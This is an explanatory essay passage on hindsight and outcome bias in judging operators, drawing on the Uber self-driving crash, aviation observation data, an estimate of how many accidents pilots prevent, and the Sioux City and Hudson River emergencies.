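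Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be useful evidence when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose one decision in ten is careless, and careless decisions lead to an accident 5 times in 1,000 while careful ones do so once in 1,000. Out of 10,000 decisions, the 1,000 careless ones lead to 5 accidents and the 9,000 careful ones lead to 9. An accident therefore raises the chance that the operator was careless from 10% to 36%, which is a good reason to investigate, although most of the accidents followed careful decisions.

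Professional training doesn't remove the bias. American anaesthesiologists had been studying malpractice claims since 1985, relying on independent reviewers to judge the care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether the severity of the injury affected such judgments. They took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care. The share who called it appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent, although the care was the same.

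A Dutch experiment found a similar effect in medical training. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored the reasoning in six written cases. Only the final sentence of each case said whether the patient did well. Scores averaged 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, with 5 or below meaning insufficient performance.

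In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists judged 48 reports and agreed far more than chance would predict on whether human error had occurred. Such agreement can support expert review, but it does not rule out bias, because reviewers who all know the outcome can all be biased in the same direction.

### Explaining conduct by character

People also tend to explain others' actions by their character and give too little weight to their circumstances. Psychologists call this the *fundamental attribution error*. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had American students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate each writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (for). Some students learned that the writer had been free to choose a side, and others that an instructor had assigned it. Although the assignment fully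 explained the essay's position, students in the second group still took the essay as a sign of belief, rating writers of pro-Castro essays at about 44 and writers of anti-Castro essays at about 23.

Accident investigators can do the same with operators. Sidney Dekker's manual *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* describes an airline crew who accepted a more direct approach to a different runway, became rushed and slightly damaged the aircraft on landing. They explained that they were late and had many connecting passengers. The investigator replied that real pilots are immune to such pressures. Dekker notes that airlines wouldn't want pilots to be immune to them.

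He also describes a VIP jet that pitched violently up and down during its descent, killing seven passengers who were not strapped in. Prosecutors charged the pilots, who had treated a warning light as a false alarm and had not switched on the seatbelt sign when the descent began. The pilots sound negligent in this account, but it omits that the light had been on for four months and that crews had no checklist for it. Slowing below 260 knots would have prevented the oscillations, but that advice was not in any manual.

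### Where the investigation stops

An investigator of the jet could stop at the pilots and recommend retraining. If she asked why they dismissed the light, she would reach the airline, which kept flying the aircraft with a known fault. If she asked why they didn't slow down, she would reach whoever wrote the manuals. All three findings would be true, but where she stops determines who gets blamed and what gets fixed.

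The chain of events behind an accident has no natural stopping point. Jens Rasmussen argued that investigators usually work backwards until they reach an event that seems a familiar explanation and that they know how to fix. An operator's mistake meets both conditions. Dekker adds practical reasons for stopping there, such as short deadlines, limited money, officials who would rather not look further, and investigators who don't know how to study the causes of an error.

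Checklists have a similar effect. If a form has boxes for fatigue and distraction but none for staffing or purchasing, investigators will mostly record tired, distracted operators. Erik Hollnagel and two colleagues studied eight investigation manuals and summed up the problem in the title of their 2009 paper, *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. An investigation's findings then shape its recommendations. According to *Investigators are human too*, the overwhelming majority of recommendations from serious incidents in health care are weak measures such as reminders, rewritten policies and retraining.

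Whether a driver made an error also depends on the standard used. Green, in *Accident Statistics on Driver Error*, distinguishes between what a driver could possibly have done and what a driver would probably have done. Suppose a child runs into the road and a car can stop in time only if its driver brakes within one second, which a few drivers manage but most don't. A driver who brakes too late has made an error under the first standard but not under the second.

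Green cites a 2009 review by Richard Holden, who found that 26 of the 27 National Transportation Safety Board investigations he examined attributed the accident to a human. Green takes this as evidence that such agencies greatly overestimate the human contribution. The figure fits that view but doesn't prove it, because people may really have contributed to 26 of the 27 accidents. To measure the bias, someone would have to use Caplan and colleagues' method and show investigators the same conduct with different outcomes.

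Tracing an accident back to earlier decisions doesn't remove hindsight bias either. A manager who postponed a repair also didn't know that an accident would follow, and her decision can look just as foolish afterwards. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper makes this point against both sides of the error debate in medicine.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it. As Dobbe summarises her argument, these operators had little or no control over the wider system that failed.

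The fatal Uber crash of March 2018 is the case people most often discuss in these terms. The test car was driving itself through Tempe at night, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off when the software was driving, and had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

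Vasquez spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact. The board found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It said that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers contributed, as did Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's lax oversight.

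In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish's term fits the different outcomes for Vasquez and Uber. It fits less well if it implies that Vasquez had no control, since she had a brake pedal and her job was to watch the road. Uber's failures don't excuse hers, but Uber decided that one person should watch a car that usually drove itself, and it could have foreseen that her attention would wander. Elish drew the term from a few cases she chose to study, so it can't show how often companies escape blame in this way.

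If Herzberg had crossed a minute later, Vasquez might have lost her job for the same behaviour, but no prosecutor would have charged her with homicide. Baron and Hershey argue that punishing worse results more severely can be sensible, because courts rarely know exactly what a person knew, and the harm is evidence of how careless they were. But the severity of a sentence is a poor guide to which part of a system needs changing.

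### Credit for good luck

Outcomes affect praise as well. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Students who knew the odds rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. When he took the gamble, they rated the choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, they rated the choice higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

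Aiyer and colleagues found that people also held the decision-maker more responsible for a successful operation than for a failed one (6.01 versus 5.51 out of 7). Neither their study nor the original bypass experiment included a group that wasn't told the outcome, so the results can't show how much of the gap is extra credit for success and how much is extra blame for failure.

Suppose ten captains whose aircraft have the same fault skip a nearby airport and try to reach their home base, an attempt that succeeds nine times in ten. Nine land safely, and some may be praised for cool judgment. The tenth crashes, and investigators criticise the decision to continue. If landing at the nearby airport would have succeeded 99 times in 100, all ten made the same bad decision. Stories of rescues come mostly from captains like the nine who landed, so they are as unreliable a guide to judgment as accident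 reports.

After a damaged aircraft lands, hindsight bias makes its survival seem likelier than it was. That makes a reckless choice look safer, but it can also make the crew's skill look less remarkable. An observer may therefore give the captain too much credit for deciding to try the landing and too little for flying it.

Undeserved praise also makes it easier to learn the wrong lesson from success, the danger Leveson warned about. A review by surgeons, *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making*, therefore recommends examining good results as well as complications, and asking whether the team was right for the right reasons.

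### What an investigator can do

According to Fischhoff's retrospective, telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, and his students could not ignore an outcome when he asked them to. He thinks helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might work. Dekker's manual recommends doing this by finding out how an operator's assessments and actions made sense to her in the circumstances. For the VIP jet, that would mean starting with a light that had been on for four months without apparent consequence.

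Some experiments support related methods. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues found that neuropsychologists showed less hindsight bias when they had to give a reason each possible diagnosis might have been correct. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions before asking for a judgment reduced outcome bias. These experiments used short written cases. They don't show that the methods would change the findings of a months-long accident investigation or reduce accidents.

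The most direct method is to hide the ending. The lead investigator of a crash can't avoid knowing it, but she can give other pilots the information the crew had, stop the account before the critical decision, and ask what they would do next. This is more reliable than asking herself what a competent pilot would have done, because Fischhoff's students failed at that kind of guess. It also matters that the pilots don't know the ending, because in Aiyer and colleagues' experiment, people who read that the operation had failed were less inclined to think that others would have chosen it.

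## Counting the accidents that operators prevent

Hiding the outcome helps a reviewer judge one decision fairly, but it doesn't tell her how many accidents operators prevent. When an operator averts an accident, usually nobody investigates, because nothing happened. Anyone who generalises from the visible cases falls into *survivorship bias* if the missing ones were different. Abraham Wald avoided it when he told Allied planners to armour their bombers where the returning aircraft had no bullet holes.

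Holbrook and colleagues want safety analysts to follow Wald and study the parts of flying where no failures show up. But Wald could draw a firmer conclusion than these analysts can, because he knew how many bombers had failed to return and could assume that enemy fire hit every part of an aircraft. An area without holes on the returning bombers was therefore probably one where hits were fatal. If a type of crosswind landing never appears in accident reports, pilots may be handling it well, or it may be safe no matter who is flying. To tell which, an analyst has to know what would have happened without the pilot.

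### What observers recorded on routine flights

Some airlines let trained observers watch crews on ordinary flights and record the problems the crews meet. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which brought together American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers, obtained summary results from 9,155 such flights worldwide. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered in the flight computer. Observers recorded bad weather as a threat on almost 60% of flights and an aircraft malfunction on 20%.

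The group concluded that pilots frequently reduce safety risks and that the aviation system relies on them by design. For example, regulators may accept less precise navigation equipment if the pilots confirm the aircraft's position on a map before take-off. Some holding patterns stored in flight computers are wrong, and airlines expect crews to catch the mistakes. An aircraft without pilots would therefore need another way to do these checks. The group based its conclusion on accidents, incidents and interviews, and did not estimate how many accidents pilots prevent. One of its three co-chairs represented the airline pilots' union, though the group also criticised pilots' manual flying skills.

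For the 20% figure, observers counted any fault in the aircraft's systems, engines, flight controls or automation that the crew detected, and any known defect that the airline had put off repairing if it affected the flight. Airlines are allowed to fly with certain items out of order, such as a thrust reverser, which the crew then has to allow for when planning the landing. The group listed the types of malfunction for the accidents and incidents it studied but not for the observed flights, so the 20% could consist mostly of minor faults.

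Deferred defects aren't always minor. In one incident, an aircraft was flying with one air data unit already out of service when a second failed, and the captain lost his displays. But the working group only counted malfunctions as a threat on 20% of normal flights, meaning something that can complicate a flight and might reduce safety margins. Holbrook and colleagues made this a stronger claim by describing the malfunctions as "requiring flight crew intervention".

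The group also reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, serious events that fell short of an accident. Malfunctions featured in more than half of the major incidents, where the crews recovered, but in only 15% of the accidents, or about four. The group chose events that involved control of the flight path and warned that its percentages do not show how often such events happen, so the figures are not evidence that crews recover from most dangerous malfunctions.

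### 157,000 interventions for every accident

In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the airline pilots' union ALPA, a NASA team used the 20% figure to compare pilots' successes with their failures. It credited them with over 157,000 interventions that kept a flight safe for each accident involving human error. The team called this a thought exercise. The article also includes a section on the union's campaign to keep at least two pilots in every airliner.

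The calculation has three steps. Worldwide, jets made about 629,000 successful flights for each accident between 2007 and 2016. If crews dealt with a malfunction on 20% of them, there were 125,800 such flights per accident. But human error does not contribute to every accident, so the team needed the number of these flights per human-error accident. The article doesn't give the share it used, but the 80% in the earlier NASA report reproduces its result:

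0.20 × 629,000 ÷ 0.80 = 157,250

The team wrongly treated every intervention as if it had kept the flight safe. It counted a crew switching off a faulty cabin fan the same as a crew regaining control after the autopilot pitched the nose up, though only the second may have prevented an accident.

The number of accidents prevented is the number of interventions multiplied by the *save fraction*, f, which is the share of interventions that prevented an accident. By the team's figures, pilots prevent 157,250 × f accidents for each one to which human error contributes, so the two numbers are equal when f is 1 in 157,250. The table shows what other values of f would imply, including how often jets would have accidents if crews never responded to malfunctions.

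| Save fraction (f) | Accidents prevented per human-error accident | Accident rate if crews left malfunctions alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16 | 1 in 560,000 flights |
| 1 in 157,000 | 1 | 1 in 350,000 flights |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 | 1 in 46,000 flights |
| 1 in 1,000 | 157 | 1 in 5,000 flights |
| 1 in 100 | 1,573 | 1 in 500 flights |

The break-even point is so low that the calculation is useful despite its flaw. If pilots contribute to more accidents than they prevent, crews could ignore about 157,000 malfunctions and expect less than one accident. Nobody has measured f, but that is hard to accept when the recorded malfunctions include autopilots that pitched the aircraft up by themselves.

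Leaving out minor faults wouldn't change this result much. If only one in 20 of the malfunctions needed any action, there would be about 7,900 interventions per human-error accident instead of 157,250, and the break-even f would rise to about 1 in 7,900. But the excluded faults could not have caused an accident, so the number of saves would stay the same, and pilots would still need only one save per human-error accident to break even.

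Several of the team's choices make the estimate less favorable to pilots. The total counts only malfunctions, omitting other problems crews deal with, such as storms and controllers' mistakes. The 80% is the top of the range, and a lower share would give more interventions per human-error accident. The 80% also includes accidents that human error only contributed to and that might have happened anyway, whereas a save must have prevented an accident.

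The result also depends on the definition of an accident. Holbrook and colleagues quote a rate of two fatal accidents per 10 million flights, and at that rate the same formula gives 1.25 million interventions for each fatal accident involving human error. The save fraction would then have to count only fatal accidents prevented, which are rarer than prevented accidents of all kinds.

### What the comparison leaves out

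Knowing f exactly would not be enough to predict what would happen if a machine replaced the pilots, because the machine would also prevent some accidents. If f were 1 in 10,000, pilots would prevent about 16 accidents for each human-error accident. A replacement that made none of the pilots' errors and had no new faults would be as safe as the pilots if it prevented about 94% of the accidents they prevent. If f were 1 in 1,000, it would have to prevent more than 99%.

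Replacing pilots would also change which malfunctions matter. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group lists an electrical failure that left a crew without displays, and several cases in which the autopilot disconnected by itself. An aircraft without pilots needs no cockpit displays, so the electrical failure might be harmless, but an autopilot disconnect would be much more dangerous because nobody on board could take over. An engineer comparing the two aircraft would therefore have to estimate how the new one would handle each kind of malfunction, since f describes only today's pilots.

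### Attempts to measure saves

Researchers have asked operators what they do on uneventful days, but the answers describe interventions, not prevented accidents. Holbrook and colleagues did not ask the airline pilots how often they had to deal with something unexpected. They did ask the tower controllers about frequency, and 11 of the 12 said they worked flexibly to add safety margin at least once per session. An extra mile between two aircraft is a sensible precaution, but on most days the aircraft would have missed each other without it.

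Safety reports also contain little about how operators prevent accidents. All 12 controllers had filed incident reports, but none had used one to describe what went right, and they regarded adapting to routine problems as "what they get paid to do". NASA's reporting system gives analysts 14 categories for the type of anomaly and 17 for the main problem, but only four for the controller's response. The controllers suggested 16 more responses, including checking a pilot's intentions and offering alternatives. These would help analysts count interventions, but people choose which events to report, so the counts wouldn't show how often each kind occurs.

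Better categories wouldn't show which actions prevented accidents either. An international list of positive actions includes rejecting a take-off, but that is safer than continuing only in some situations. A reviewer who ticks that box may be recording only that the flight ended well. The list does have a "providence" category, so reviewers can attribute some good outcomes to luck.

Trained observers have trouble as well. The working group read observers' notes on how crews had managed automation and found that some observers had rated crews outstanding just for following standard procedures. Nearly 40% of the outstanding ratings for the period before take-off didn't include enough detail to show what the crew had done to earn them. No one can estimate from such notes how many accidents the crews prevented.

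The NASA team's study of flight recorders came closer, because its software scored each flight's risk of being too fast at 1,000 feet, from 0 to 1, and the team looked for scores that rose and then fell. But fast flights made up half of the sample used to train the software, and they are presumably much rarer in normal service. If one flight in 100 is too fast at that height, a score of 0.9 means a real chance of about 8%, because the many more normal flights produce false alarms. An analyst who counted every high score that later fell as an averted event would greatly overstate how many events the pilots had averted.

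Being too fast at 1,000 feet is also far from an accident. It is one sign of an *unstabilised approach*, in which the aircraft is not properly settled for landing. Crews are supposed to abandon such approaches and try again, but in the observers' data only 3% did so. 87% landed with everything within limits, and 10% landed safely but exceeded some limit, for example by touching down slightly long.

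These figures are valuable because they show what happened when crews did not intervene. Every crew that continued landed safely, which suggests that few of the abandoned landings prevented an accident. However, the crews who abandoned their landings may have had worse approaches, and 9,155 flights are too few to reveal a danger that causes one crash in 100,000 approaches. Abandoning the landing had its own problems, since 98% of the crews who did so exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

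Crews also spend some of their effort fixing their own mistakes, and those corrections shouldn't count in their favour. Observers found that crews caught 52% of their errors in using automation before the errors led to anything further. Malfunctions are a fairer basis for the comparison because pilots rarely cause them.

### What would settle the save fraction

Accident counts won't determine f soon. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, where one operation in 10 million ends in a fatal accident, a safety measure's effect can take up to six years to appear, by which time thousands of other things have changed.

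A better approach would start with a random sample of interventions, including routine ones, and sort them by how serious the problem was. Suppose 99% of malfunctions are harmless, and the remaining 1% would each have a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident if the crew did nothing. Then f is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Researchers could spend most of their effort on the serious 1%, which must include nearly all the prevented accidents. For airliners, they would first need a list of the types of malfunction on the observed flights, which is missing.

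For each serious case, researchers could recreate the situation in a simulator and run it many times without the operator's intervention. They would have to keep the other protections in place, because the captain shouldn't be credited with preventing an accident that the co-pilot or a terrain warning would have prevented anyway. Pilots who don't know how the real flight ended could judge the cases that a simulator can't reproduce. Researchers could also search flight recorder data for crews who missed a fault or left it alone, and see how those flights ended.

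A fairly small study could show that f is above the break-even point of 1 in 157,000. If f were exactly at that point, a random sample of 1,000 interventions would have a 0.6% chance of containing a save, so a single clear save would be strong evidence that pilots prevent more accidents than they contribute to. To be 95% confident that f is below the break-even point, researchers would have to examine about 470,000 interventions without finding a save.

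The save would have to be very clear, however. If reviewers mistake one harmless intervention in 1,000 for a save, they will report about 157 saves per human-error accident even if pilots never save anyone. Hindsight bias therefore matters a great deal, because a reviewer who has seen many dangerous malfunctions and is slightly too generous could greatly overstate the number of saves. A reviewer who is slightly too strict could miss every real one.

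Software companies could measure f more easily than airlines. Many services try to recover from a failure automatically, for example by restarting or going back to an earlier version, and alert an on-call engineer if that doesn't work. A count of the failures engineers fixed would have the same weakness as the 157,000, since some of those services would have recovered a minute later without help. But a company can deliberately break a test copy of its service, keep the engineers away, and see how long it stays down. By repeating this with the kinds of failure that engineers usually fix, it can estimate what share of their interventions were saves. The estimate would leave out unfamiliar failures that no one thought to test, which is where defenders of the operator expect people to help most.

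## Sioux City, the Hudson River and other celebrated saves

The best-known examples of operators coping with such unfamiliar failures are two US airline flights, United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989 and US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009. Neither crew had a procedure that fitted its emergency. Investigators reconstructed both flights almost second by second from their recorders, then had other pilots try the same emergencies in simulators. These trials give some evidence, missing for most saves, of what might otherwise have happened.

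### United 232

On 19 July 1989 a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 was flying from Denver to Chicago with 296 people on board. At 3:16 p.m. the engine in its tail blew apart at 37,000 feet. The NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) traces the failure to a tiny pocket of brittle metal in the fan disk, a 370-pound titanium wheel that holds the engine's fan blades. The pocket had formed during manufacture, and a crack had grown from it over 15,503 flights. United's inspectors had examined the disk 760 flights before the accident, when the crack was nearly half an inch long, but missed it.

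Pilots of a DC-10 can move its control surfaces only with hydraulic pressure. The manufacturer had therefore installed three separate hydraulic systems, each able to keep the aircraft under control on its own, and had run their pipes along different routes. Fragments of the disk cut the pipes of two systems in the tail, the failing engine tore away parts of the third, and all three drained. The manufacturer, the FAA and United had thought this so unlikely that pilots had no procedure for it.

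The first officer, who was flying, could not stop the aircraft from turning right and descending. Captain Al Haynes took over, but the controls did not respond to him either. He then reduced the thrust of the left wing engine, and the aircraft rolled back to level. The greater thrust on the right swung the nose left, and because the wings were swept back, this also rolled the aircraft left.

The crew started a backup pump, but it had no fluid to pump. They called United's maintenance centre in San Francisco, but the engineers there could tell them nothing new. About 13 minutes after the failure, Dennis Fitch, an off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling in first class, came forward to help. Haynes sent him back to look at the wings and then gave him the throttles, so that the captain and first officer could keep working the flight controls. Fitch needed both hands, because the aircraft kept pulling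 to the right and the two remaining engines had to run at different settings.

He also had to deal with a slow pitching motion called a *phugoid*. When an aircraft's elevators can't move, it tends to return to one particular speed. If it flies slower than that, it loses lift, drops its nose and speeds up. It then gains too much lift, climbs and slows down again, in a cycle that takes about a minute. Pilots with working controls stop this motion without noticing it. On Flight 232 a change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to take effect, so Fitch had to correct each swing well before it happened, while steering with the same two throttles.

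Controllers had planned for the aircraft to land at Sioux City, Iowa, on a runway nearly 9,000 feet long. But the aircraft could hardly turn left, and the crew ended up in line with a closed runway of 6,600 feet, where waiting fire engines had to move. Eighteen seconds before impact, Haynes told Fitch to close the throttles, as a pilot would in a normal landing. Fitch refused, because thrust was the crew's only means of controlling the aircraft. Just above the ground the right wing dropped, and its tip hit first. The aircraft was travelling at about 215 knots, and it broke up and burned. 112 people died, one of them a month later, and 184 survived.

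The NTSB then programmed a DC-10 simulator to behave like the damaged aircraft and had airline captains, instructors and test pilots fly it. They could control speed, direction, descent rate or touchdown point separately, but hardly ever all at once. Landing at a chosen point and speed was "a highly random event". The board concluded that nobody could train crews for this, that the aircraft could not have landed successfully on a runway, and that the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

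### What saved people at Sioux City

Without Haynes's use of the engines in the first minutes, everyone would probably have died. According to AeroSafety World, James Reason credited it with stopping the aircraft from turning onto its back and falling out of the sky. Fitch's contribution is harder to estimate. The crew had kept the aircraft in the air for 13 minutes before he arrived, but they might not have reached an airport if one of them had also had to work both throttles by hand. The NTSB saw the four pilots' cooperation as a sign of the value of the teamwork training that United had been giving for a decade.

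The aircraft's condition also helped. Both wing engines kept running, the tail stayed on, and the wheels could drop into place without hydraulic power. The control tower alerted the airport's fire service about 35 minutes before the crash, and the local emergency services had held a drill the month before. Thirty-four ambulances came, some from 60 miles away.

The flight had both good and bad luck. The weather was clear, the land was flat, and an instructor on that type of aircraft happened to be on board. But when the first fire engines ran out of water, the truck that should have refilled them couldn't pump because a plastic part had turned sideways in a hose, and the fire spread into the cabin.

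### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 took off from New York's LaGuardia Airport with 155 people on board. Two minutes later, at about 2,800 feet, it flew into a flock of Canada geese. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), each engine took in at least two birds of about eight pounds, much more than its designers had to allow for, and the engines could no longer produce enough thrust to keep the aircraft flying. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had nearly 20,000 flying hours. His first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, had qualified on the A320 two weeks earlier.

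| Seconds after the birds hit | What the crew did |
|---|---|
| 8–10 | Sullenberger switches on the engines' ignition and starts the auxiliary power unit, which can supply electricity if the engines don't |
| 12 | He takes control from Skiles |
| 17 | He asks Skiles for the checklist for losing both engines |
| 22 | He radios that they are turning back to LaGuardia |
| 39 | Skiles begins the checklist |
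| 54 | Sullenberger turns down a runway at LaGuardia and says they may end up in the Hudson |
| 95 | He asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey |
| 120 | He tells the passengers to brace |
| 130 | The controller offers a runway at Teterboro, and he replies that they can't do it |
| 153 | Skiles reports that the engines have not restarted, and Sullenberger asks for the flaps |
| 212 | The aircraft lands on the river |

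Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, since an airliner spends most of its time at high altitude, and had not considered writing one for low altitude. The checklist called for a speed of 300 knots to restart the engines, but the aircraft never went faster than 214. Skiles kept trying, but he had no time for the second part or the third, which covered landing on water.

Crews had complained about having to switch between checklists, so in 2005 Airbus added the steps for ditching to the engine-failure checklist, but it left out a step that silences the ground-proximity alarms. On Flight 1549 those alarms went off repeatedly during the descent, and on an A320 they override the warning that the aircraft is flying too slowly.

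### Could the Airbus have reached a runway?

In April 2009 pilots flew the same emergency in Airbus's simulators in Toulouse. They made 20 attempts to reach an airport, each starting just before the engines failed. The NTSB discarded five because of bad data or simulator faults. In the results below, the pilots turned towards the airport immediately.

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
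| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **15** | **8** |

These pilots knew what was about to happen and had already decided what to do. To allow for the time a real crew would need, investigators also tried a return to LaGuardia's runway 13 after a 35-second delay, and that attempt failed. A single failure is weak evidence, because a manoeuvre that works half the time could easily fail on one try. But the result fits the physics, since a gliding aircraft loses height while the crew decides what to do.

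Nearly half of the immediate turns in the tests ended in failure, which could have meant crashing into a city, so MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) goes too far in reporting that the tests showed Sullenberger could have made it back safely. Airbus said that returning to LaGuardia was technically feasible but that the pilots had made the right decision. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a similar conclusion from the NTSB, which favoured the river over trying to reach an airport. Sullenberger had no such results to go by, and he had turned down the first runway within a minute.

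The pilots in Toulouse also practised landing on the river, starting from 1,500 feet. They aimed to descend at half a degree below level, the angle engineers had assumed when they certified the aircraft for ditching. Of the 12 usable attempts, 11 came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. An Airbus test pilot made the only shallower descent, by levelling off just above the water at high speed and letting the aircraft slow until it settled. Sullenberger came down at 3.4 degrees, steeper than most of them, though he had just spent three minutes dealing with a real emergency. His quick decision to use the river was probably his most valuable contribution.

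### What the Airbus, the ferries and the weather contributed

A wing stalls, or loses lift, if it meets the air at too steep an angle. The A320's computers have a feature Airbus calls *flight envelope protection*, which in normal mode keeps the wing below that angle even if the pilot pulls the control stick all the way back. Sullenberger did this in the last seconds. According to Airbus's simulation, the protection was active from 150 feet until the aircraft touched the water.

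This protection mattered because the aircraft was flying slowly. It glides furthest at about 223 knots with its flaps up, and Sullenberger flew much of the descent at between 185 and 193. The NTSB attributed his difficulty in holding his intended speed on the final approach to his workload, and listed that difficulty among the reasons the fuselage broke. The computers made a stall very unlikely, but they also weakened the effect of his last attempts to raise the nose, so the wing's angle to the airflow was 13 to 14 degrees when the limit was 17.5. A steeper angle might have produced a little more lift and a gentler landing. The aircraft was descending at 12.5 feet per second when it hit the water, more than three times the rate its designers had assumed. The rear fuselage broke, water came in, and the rafts at the back were unusable.

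The aircraft carried rafts only because it happened to be equipped for long flights over water, though this flight didn't require that equipment. The NTSB (2010) said in a press release that many of the 64 people in the forward rafts would probably have been in the river without them. It was January, and cold water can kill within minutes.

The first rescuers were ferry captains, some of whom had seen the aircraft come down. One ferry arrived about four minutes after the landing and six more within the next six minutes. Their company had been running its own drills before the accident. It had also asked to join the region's mass-casualty exercises, but the emergency agencies had not let it.

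The Hudson was calm that day. In 1974 French engineers had tested water landings with a model of a different airliner. The fuselage broke every time the model landed against the swell, and in 7 tests out of 10 when it landed parallel to the swell. Everyone on the Hudson flight survived, with five serious injuries. The NTSB concluded that this outcome was mostly due to "a series of fortuitous circumstances", including the visibility, the calm water, the nearby boats, the rafts and the crew's experience.

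### Crews in similar trouble

People remember these two flights because so many passengers lived, so using them as evidence risks survivorship bias. One way to test for it is to look at other crews who had the same kind of emergency.

| Flight | Emergency | On board | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines 123, 1985 | All hydraulics and most of the tail fin lost | 524 | 4 |
| United 232, 1989 | All hydraulics lost | 296 | 184 |
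| DHL freighter, Baghdad, 2003 | All hydraulics lost | 3 | 3 |
| US Airways 1549, 2009 | Birds in both engines after take-off | 155 | 155 |
| Ural Airlines 178, 2019 | Birds in both engines after take-off | 233 | 233 |
| Jeju Air 2216, 2024 | Birds in both engines before landing | 181 | 2 |

On the Japan Airlines flight, a Boeing 747, the rear wall of the pressurised cabin gave way because of a faulty repair. The crew tried to steer with the engines, as Haynes later did, and kept the aircraft in the air for about half an hour before it hit a mountain. They may have been just as skilful, but they had lost most of the fin, which keeps an aircraft pointing straight, and they were flying over mountains instead of Iowa farmland. In Baghdad, a missile hit the wing of a DHL Airbus soon after take-off, and its three crew landed it using only engine thrust for control.

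Two of the three crews reached an airport. If these flights were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The comparison should also include two near misses that few people remember. The NTSB lists a Boeing 747 in 1971 and a Lockheed L-1011 in 1981 that each lost three of their four hydraulic systems and landed safely because the fourth still worked.

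The three bird strikes differ just as much. Ural Airlines' captain landed his Airbus wheels-up in a maize field near Moscow, and everyone survived. Birds struck both engines of the Jeju Air aircraft as it approached Muan in South Korea. The crew broke off the landing, came back from the opposite direction and landed with the wheels up. The aircraft slid off the end of the runway and hit a concrete structure holding navigation antennas. In July 2025 investigators told the victims' families that the crew had shut down the left engine although the right one was more badly damaged. The families objected that this blamed the pilots too early. If the finding holds, shutting down the left engine removed thrust the crew could have used, but the concrete structure would still have been deadly to any aircraft that overran the runway.

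Sioux City and the Hudson prove that people can find a way out of an emergency that designers had ruled out or overlooked. One case is enough to prove that, but finding out how often people manage it would require collecting every such emergency, including the ones that ended badly and the ones too minor for the news.

In a 2005 NASA report cited by the NTSB, Burian and two colleagues described a review of emergencies that people had submitted to NASA's voluntary reporting system. Crews handled more than 86% of "textbook" emergencies well, meaning those for which a good checklist exists, but only about 7% of the others. People choose which events to report, and a crew can handle an emergency badly and still land safely, so these shares don't show how often such emergencies end in disaster. But the gap is large, and it is awkward for both sides. Crews do best in the emergencies that engineers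 understand well enough to write procedures for, which are also the easiest to automate. They do much worse in the unforeseen ones, which defenders of human operators cite as the reason to keep crews, though an automatic system with no response to them might do even worse.

### Reason's ingredients of a heroic recovery

Reason tried to work out what successful rescuers have in common. According to AeroSafety World, he separated hazards that are certain to recur from those that are possible but unlikely. For recurring hazards, he thought, an organisation needs to identify the threat, develop and practise a response well in advance, and have people who recognise in time when to use it. That means seeing the important signs, understanding them and predicting what will happen next.

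For unlikely hazards he put more weight on "irreplaceable people". He thought Flight 232 was a team effort but that Haynes's personality and management of the cockpit were the key. He also thought rescuers need to choose the right way of deciding, whether by relying on instinct, following a rule, comparing options or inventing something new. Skiles was following a rule when he worked through the checklist. Sullenberger had no time to compare runways carefully, and Haynes had to invent a solution.

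Reason also valued, in any emergency, "realistic optimism", a stubborn belief that things will turn out all right. The cockpit recording from Sioux City does not fit this well. About 14 minutes after the failure, Haynes told his crew that they wouldn't make the runway, and he later told the senior flight attendant that he had doubts about the outcome. He kept working on the problem anyway. Persistence may matter more than optimism, or Reason may have read optimism into crews because their emergencies ended well.

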